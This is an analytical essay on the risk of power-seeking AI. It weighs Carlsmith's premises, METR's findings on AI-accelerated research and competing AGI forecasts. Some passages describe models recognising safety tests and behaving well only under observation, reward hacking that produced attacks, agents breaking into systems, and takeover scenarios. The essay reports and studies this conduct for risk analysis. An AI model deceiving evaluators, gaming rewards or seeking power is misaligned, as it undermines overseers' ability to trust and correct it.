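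Good behaviour in safety tests may prove little if a model can recognise the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a new model has a harmful aim, and that a harmless model always passes. If a harmful model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a harmful aim to about 2%. If a harmful model can recognise the tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%.

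Carlsmith gives a good reason to be less gloomy. Evolution often favoured creatures that sought power, whereas developers will select against power-seeking. A trained system might have a faulty goal and still never consider seizing power to achieve it, much as most people never consider murder as a way to get promoted. He doubts that this would be easy to achieve, because the system would have to understand exactly how power could help it and consistently ignore that. But developers only need the system to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit those situations as well as the system's goals. This is partly why he gave the third premise a probability of only 40%.

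Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment supports both sides of the argument. Training strongly affected the model's tendency to attack, so better training could reduce the danger, but developers could also create a dangerous tendency by accident while training for something else.

### Would people use dangerous systems, and would they stop in time?

Even a greedy company has reason to be careful, because it would lose its customers if it caused a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organisations usually require a system to work well on low-stakes tasks before they give it important ones. A system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to endanger people would probably fail long before then.

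This argument is strong for systems whose faults show early, but it doesn't cover a system that behaves well until it can gain by behaving badly. Competition also weakens the argument. If a careful company spends an extra year on testing, a less careful one can take its customers, and governments face similar pressure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. They think such a race would lower safety standards. They also doubt that China is yet racing to build superintelligence, so the pressure may come partly from a mistaken belief about a rival.

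In Carlsmith's fourth premise, AI systems have already caused about a trillion dollars of damage. His 40% for the fifth premise implies a 60% chance that people would then regain control. Governments could ban certain systems, companies could recall products, and people could use other AI systems to help contain the dangerous ones. People have sometimes limited their use of a technology before. Several countries built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans, although the obstacles are mainly ethical. An AI seeking power would also find it hard to hide any large project.

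One of the most popular reasons for optimism is that people should have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

Carlsmith replies that noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and a hasty repair may change what a system does under observation without changing its aims. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so warnings may become rarer as the danger grows, and people may conclude that they have fixed the problem. Some developers may carry on despite the warnings because they think the risk is small or the profit worth it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about global warming by the 1980s, but emissions continued. Carlsmith admits that harm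 from AI might appear sooner than harm from carbon dioxide and be easier to trace to its source, and either difference would make a strong response more likely.

The amount of warning people would get therefore matters more than the number of checkpoints. If ten chances to intervene were spread over twenty years, legislators would have time to argue, fail and try again, but if all ten came within six months, they might pass before a parliament had held its first hearing.

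Critics in the press more often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is doing now, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the related complaint, also made by Marcus, that this talk drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted investors and made people worry.

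### Successors unlike us

Hanson rejects the assumption behind the sixth premise, that losing control to AI would be a disaster. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Quillette, he argues that much of the fear is hostility towards descendants who will be unlike us. Every generation has seen its children adopt strange values, and over enough centuries our biological descendants would probably become as foreign to us as machines. AI systems learn from human culture and do work that people want done, so Hanson thinks we should see them as another kind of offspring.

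He is right that some of the fear is about change itself, and that a world run by people in the year 3000 might horrify us too. But most parents hand control to their children gradually, and they survive the handover. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers should expect to be alive then, and a person who loses a home and a vote to machines has a complaint unrelated to what distant descendants will be like. Carlsmith also agrees that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, especially if they turn out to deserve moral concern, but he objects to people having it forced on them by systems they built without understanding.

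The sixth premise also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, while Swoboda and colleagues would reserve the term mainly for extinction. If disempowerment had a 20% chance of killing everyone, Carlsmith's other credences would give about a 1% chance of extinction by this route. Someone half persuaded by Hanson, who gave the sixth premise 50%, would get a total of 2.7% instead of Carlsmith's 5.1%. Hanson's objection therefore matters for deciding what we should want, but it changes the total less than a similar doubt about whether developers can control their systems, which could easily cut the total by a factor of four.

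### What multiplication does to the answer

Multiplying six guesses can give a misleadingly low result. If you think each step of an argument is 80% likely, six steps give 26%, and splitting the same argument into ten steps at 80% gives 11%. People rarely feel comfortable giving a step a probability as high as 98%, so the same argument tends to look less likely when it is split into more steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

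It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the fifth premise, the reader has to picture a world in which AI systems have sought power and done enormous damage despite everyone's precautions. A reader who still has today's fairly calm world in mind will probably give that premise too low a probability.

Carlsmith recognises both problems and includes an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. He also points out that the result is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacked one of his required properties might seek power anyway. People misusing AI would add to the risk. Someone who accepts the 5% should therefore put the total risk from AI somewhat higher.

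There are also reasons for a lower estimate. Carlsmith says that his scenario feels like a very specific way for the future to go, and that such visions usually turn out wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but it is hard to know whether he allowed enough.

The result is imprecise. If every credence is ten percentage points too high, the product should be 1.6%. If the first five are ten points too low and the sixth premise is certain, it should be nearly 13%. Few people could say whether their credence in a premise like the third is 40% or 50%, so the method can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% risk. Gold's complaint about numbers without data applies here.

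The premises are more useful for working out what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate of the risk. If the first two are certain, the remaining four must average about 18% each (using the geometric mean) for the total risk to be 0.1%, and about 84% each for it to be 50%. Someone who dismisses the whole argument should therefore be able to say which premise is very unlikely, or why several are. To think disaster is the most likely outcome, a person has to be confident that alignment will be hard, that dangerous systems will be used anyway, and that people will fail to correct them.

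### AI that improves AI

Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on a sudden leap in AI ability, but such a leap would make several of his premises more likely because it would leave less time to test systems and correct mistakes. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how one could happen. A machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an intelligence explosion.

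Better AI can write the programs that train its successors and help design their chips. It also brings in money to buy more chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that the early stages of this process may have begun, given how much AI companies now rely on coding agents. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the researchers saw at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey measures opinion, but researchers can now measure the early stages directly.

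From August to October 2026, a team from METR examined Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They also read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

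METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively estimated that help from AI explains about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's understanding was that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

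The estimate is much less certain than the headline suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's staff disagreed about parts of it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The measurements also come mainly from well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same caveat about an earlier acceleration, which seems to have begun with the release of reasoning models in 2024.

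That earlier change doesn't easily explain METR's result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, so the slower pace already reflects more than a year of reasoning models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors.) Some real acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely, but a doubling is only a middle estimate.

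### How much faster are the researchers?

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute three units, triple what they did before. If compute had contributed only half a unit, algorithms would have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithms, because it is uncertain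 how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, that gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays on its old path, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelve times.

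The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answer depends on how much labour matters relative to compute, which nobody has measured well. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, the required speed-up in labour is under four times with a labour exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and about 21 times with an exponent of 0.3. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, the original method gives only about three times. People are also bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up, so the staff's estimate can't settle the matter.

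Cotra says simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would predict superintelligence within a year. She thinks this is the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. Mowshowitz also thinks a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement, but he lists several ways the extrapolation could be wrong, including bottlenecks and mistaken estimates.

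### Sooner is different from explosive

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that METR's results are strong evidence that AI will take over AI research sooner than people expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An explosion happens only if the whole loop is strong enough to speed up even without faster growth in computing power. He thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in AI recently produced a large increase in useful labour.

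He is less sure about the second. Some economists expected that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel nearly all the benefit of extra labour, and a doubling of progress rules that out. But compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also show their benefits only in very large training runs, so researchers couldn't discover them until bigger data centres were built. On the last step, he thinks the evidence now favours an explosion slightly more than before. Overall, he says an explosion still may or may not happen.

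The pace of AI progress depends heavily on the strength of the loop. Suppose some measure of AI ability first doubles in six months, and each doubling makes research 50% faster. If each new doubling takes 30% more work than the last, the second takes about 5.2 months, the third about 4.5, and ten doublings take just under three years. If each takes 70% more work than the last, progress slows, and ten doublings take more than nine years. Both cases start at the same speed, so it would be hard to tell from one year of fast progress which one we are in.

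David Thorstad argues that the second kind of case is more realistic. Rendall and colleagues count his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest critiques of the idea. Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, that computing eventually meets physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance. He thinks a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

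The history of chips is good evidence that each step gets harder, but chipmakers kept up their exponential pace for decades by adding researchers. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, whereas a company with enough chips can copy an AI researcher in seconds. Thorstad's evidence is therefore strongest against an explosion that continues through many doublings. It is much less reassuring about the next few, which might be enough to make current safety methods useless. Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and thinks society couldn't handle that.

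Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did, because people have to find uses for an invention, reorganise their work around it and make it safe. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity took about forty years to raise factory productivity noticeably. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that even a brilliant AI can do little until people give it resources and authority, which people can choose to do slowly.

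That is a good reason to doubt that a jump in AI ability would quickly give AI much more control over hospitals, courts or armies, and it makes Carlsmith's fifth premise less likely. The reason is weaker inside the AI companies, where the people who build a new model can use it the same day without having to retrain a whole industry. If METR is right, this is already happening at Anthropic. Slow adoption elsewhere would keep AI out of many important jobs, but it could also leave banks and governments defending themselves against AI systems several generations newer than their own tools.

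## Putting dates on the threat

People have more time to prepare for AI that could take power from them if it arrives later. Forecasters estimate the arrival date in two main ways. They ask well-informed people, or they measure a trend and extend it until it reaches a chosen level. In 2026 the two methods gave dates more than twenty years apart.

### What LEAP's experts expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from the survey round held from 20 April to 11 May.

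LEAP defined AGI as an AI system that is on sale and costs at most five times as much to run as paying people to do the same work. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. LEAP asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. This gives the question a clear test, but the panel could take years to agree after AGI arrives.

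AGI is as likely as not by 2050 only if we assume it comes before 2100, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. The cumulative probability for any year is the chance that AGI comes before 2100 multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year, assuming it comes before 2100.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
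| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, seven years after the headline date. If 2039 passes without AGI, the same figures imply a 25% chance that it comes by 2050 (20 points out of the remaining 80).

These overall figures are approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two figures gives about 86%, 16% and 20%, and the median of those is 20%. Multiplying medians would be exact if the experts who were surest of AGI always expected it soonest. That is probably closer to the truth than this example, but we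 can't confirm it from the published medians.

### Extending a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, relies more on trends. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate when it will arrive from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially:

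months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses in August were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten has a larger effect, moving the date to early 2030. The target matters least, since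 raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

The project's full model also makes estimates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because all three use the same model of how computing power and algorithms will improve, and Kokotajlo guessed the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing views.

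AI companies' revenue shows how extrapolation can go wrong. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from annual revenue of about $20 billion for the leading AI companies, growing about 4.1 times a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the current output of the world economy. Either AI will have transformed the economy by then or revenue growth will have slowed, and we can't tell which from the trend. The project gives this method some weight but notes that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

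Forecasters can at least test curves before extending them. Epoch AI fits several kinds of curve to part of the historical record and checks how well each predicts the rest. This guards against choosing a curve because it looks dramatic, but a curve that predicted past data well can still be wrong about the future.

The three authors' forecasts for the Automated Coder in August also show how much judgement remains in a model-based forecast.

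| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They used the same model but chose their own inputs and then adjusted the results. Lifland moved the date later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The medians are about two years apart, but Lifland gives a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder won't arrive until after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gives the same chance that it won't arrive until after April 2030.

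### The November update

These dates also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring. Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

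Their simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times, the figure they inferred from METR's report. The median date in those histories was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a slower speed-up in May 2026.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues reasonably take the surprise as evidence for earlier dates, but it is also a reason to trust the model less. They could not find out why it was wrong, so using it to forecast the next step is risky.

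Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI explains as much of the acceleration as METR thinks. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training models, but not in computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more of the latter. Tadepalli calculates that doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

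Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up about 40% of their colleagues to keep the best models, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked them to compare its best models with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the speed-up over having no AI must be larger. The gap between 40% and 98% is still a good reason to be wary of the highest figures.

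In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If there is no deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Why the forecasts are decades apart

Some of the gap between these dates and LEAP's comes from the choice of milestone. An AI could replace programmers at an AI company long before it outperformed most accountants, lawyers and managers. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2030 for a model that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks, twenty years before their median date for AGI.

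LEAP also requires AGI to be on sale and limits its cost, so a system that costs ten times as much as the people it replaces would not qualify. A system that a company keeps for its own use would not qualify either, but it could meet the AI Futures Project's milestones.

The two groups also make different assumptions about how people will respond. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. LEAP did not ask its experts to assume this in their AGI forecast, so they could allow for regulation, war or a shortage of investment. If you accept a 50% chance of some milestone before 2028 when nobody slows development, and you think there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, your overall estimate should be 35%.

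This doesn't fully explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Such AI would be at least as capable as LEAP's AGI. If we spread LEAP's first 20 percentage points of probability evenly over the years to the end of 2039, only two or three points fall before 2028. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report, so some of them may now expect AGI sooner, but they would have to raise their estimates more than tenfold to agree with Lifland and colleagues.

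The main disagreement is over what happens after AI takes over AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, mastering every other field is one more research problem, and automated researchers solve it quickly. People who expect a longer wait often argue that AI would need data from those fields that takes time to collect. A system can test a new training method on a computer overnight, but it might need years of real cases to learn which legal strategies work. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only AI research, so its results can't settle the disagreement.

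Trend models therefore deserve more weight for milestones inside AI companies, where they use recent measurements of the relevant work. For AGI in every occupation, they depend on a step that nobody has observed. LEAP's dates could still be wrong, especially since superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than experts have, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

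### How wording moves the answer

Small changes in a survey question can also move the forecast date by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 on behalf of the research group AI Impacts. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked others about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

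The 50% dates for all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. That gap is more than five times the 13 years by which the date for all tasks had moved closer since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found a similar gap among 352 researchers, who put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

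Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They told the people asked about tasks, but not those asked about occupations, to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made them think of particular obstacles. Some may also have thought about physical work, or how long employers would take to adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

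The way the question was asked also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers for the chance that machines could do all tasks within 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% date was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally.

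They also avoided the problem of multiplying medians by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves, which keeps each person's answers together. But this type of curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that machines will never do everything.

An earlier LEAP question about progress by the end of 2030 offered three scenarios, called slow, moderate and rapid. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee in some homes. Critics objected that this left no choice for people who expected less progress. A co-author of the survey replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is a fair defence of the answers, but calling so much progress slow may still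 have encouraged people to expect more.

The other problem was more serious. LEAP asked what share of its panel would eventually choose each scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" should answer 30%, and so should one who was only 51% sure, so the answer doesn't show how likely either thinks slow progress is. The institute corrected its description of the results. LEAP's AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

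### Why the date of AGI is not the date of the threat

Even if we knew exactly when AGI would arrive, we would not know when AI becomes a threat. Mowshowitz separates the date when a capability exists from several others, including when it affects the physical world, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. People could lose the ability to change the outcome without noticing, so if they wait for a visible takeover, they might act too late.

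Some dangers can come well before AGI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they were far from outperforming the best professionals in every office job. An AI that was excellent at hacking but poor at tax law would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition, but it would be just as dangerous to a bank. LEAP's cost limit also matters little for such dangers, because a hostile government might pay fifty times a human hacker's wages for a system that could shut down an enemy's power grid. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, decades before LEAP's median date for AGI.

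Other dangers may come later than the capability behind them. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress was by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the groups nearly agreed, with the experts at 20.5% and the superforecasters at 18%.

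The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent such extreme changes. The sample was tiny, but it shows that two people can agree on when a capability will arrive and still disagree about the danger by a factor of more than thirty.

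Economists also expect AI's effects to take time. A survey reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* asked them to assume rapid AI progress. Their median forecast was that the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050. That is a large drop, but most adults would still be in the workforce. The forecast is weaker evidence about human control, because people can keep their jobs while handing over important decisions to AI. For example, a bank could employ as many loan officers as before but have them sign whatever its AI recommends.

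LEAP's curve gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, but the threat could arrive later or earlier than AGI. If companies and armies were slow to rely on AI, so that it could threaten people's control only eleven years after AGI arrived, the chance that the threat had arrived by 2050 would be 20%, which is the chance of AGI by 2039. If a narrower system could pose the same threat five years before AGI, the chance would be about 47%. Both figures are the chance that AI will be capable of doing the harm by 2050, which is higher than the chance that it will do it.

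## Checking the record of the forecasters

One way to choose between forecasts that differ by decades is to look at how earlier ones turned out. The most famous early predictions about AI expected human-level machines far too soon, but most of the recent predictions that have come due underestimated progress.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". People often date the remark to 1965 and quote it against anyone who forecasts AGI. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960 and points out that Simon's view was less extreme than the quotation suggests, because he also expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. His technical claim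 was still wrong, since machines in 1980 could not do most human jobs.

Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, pushed back his best guess for when somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by sixteen years. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century, and by 1970 he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years.

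The worst prediction from this period may have been made up. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But he did write in 1967, incorrectly, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

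Their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. Although the largest group expected no such computer before 2022, a majority expected one by then, and none had been built.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that experts and non-experts alike most often predict AI will arrive 15 to 25 years away. A date at that distance is close enough to be interesting, but the forecaster won't have to answer for it soon. LEAP's median of 2050 was 24 years away when its experts gave it, within that range, which is a reason for some suspicion, although a popular interval can still be the right one. Better evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. The blog Cold Takes describes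 a wide search for systematic studies of how futurists' predictions turned out, and the main finding was that their record is hard to judge.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the general public, the heads of AI companies and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

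Forecasters made one of their largest errors on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. After joining LEAP's panel in August 2025, Todd forecast that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, written as an aggressive scenario, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

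Hardly anyone foresaw what happened in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

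Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But Todd's revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

Many of these misses have the same cause, so they count against the forecasters less than the same number of independent misses would. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Someone who expected it to fade would have predicted too little progress in mathematics and coding, and too little revenue.

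A group that took the faster pace seriously did better. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
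|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

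So people who are very worried about AI don't always exaggerate its progress. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern, which they expected to be about three times as high as it was. Within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough comparison of forecasters on existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute behind LEAP ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

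Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates of 1% or more, and another quarter gave estimates close to zero.

Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded participants on the long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts. They also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had moved the other much. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts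 about the distant future but not about the next few years.

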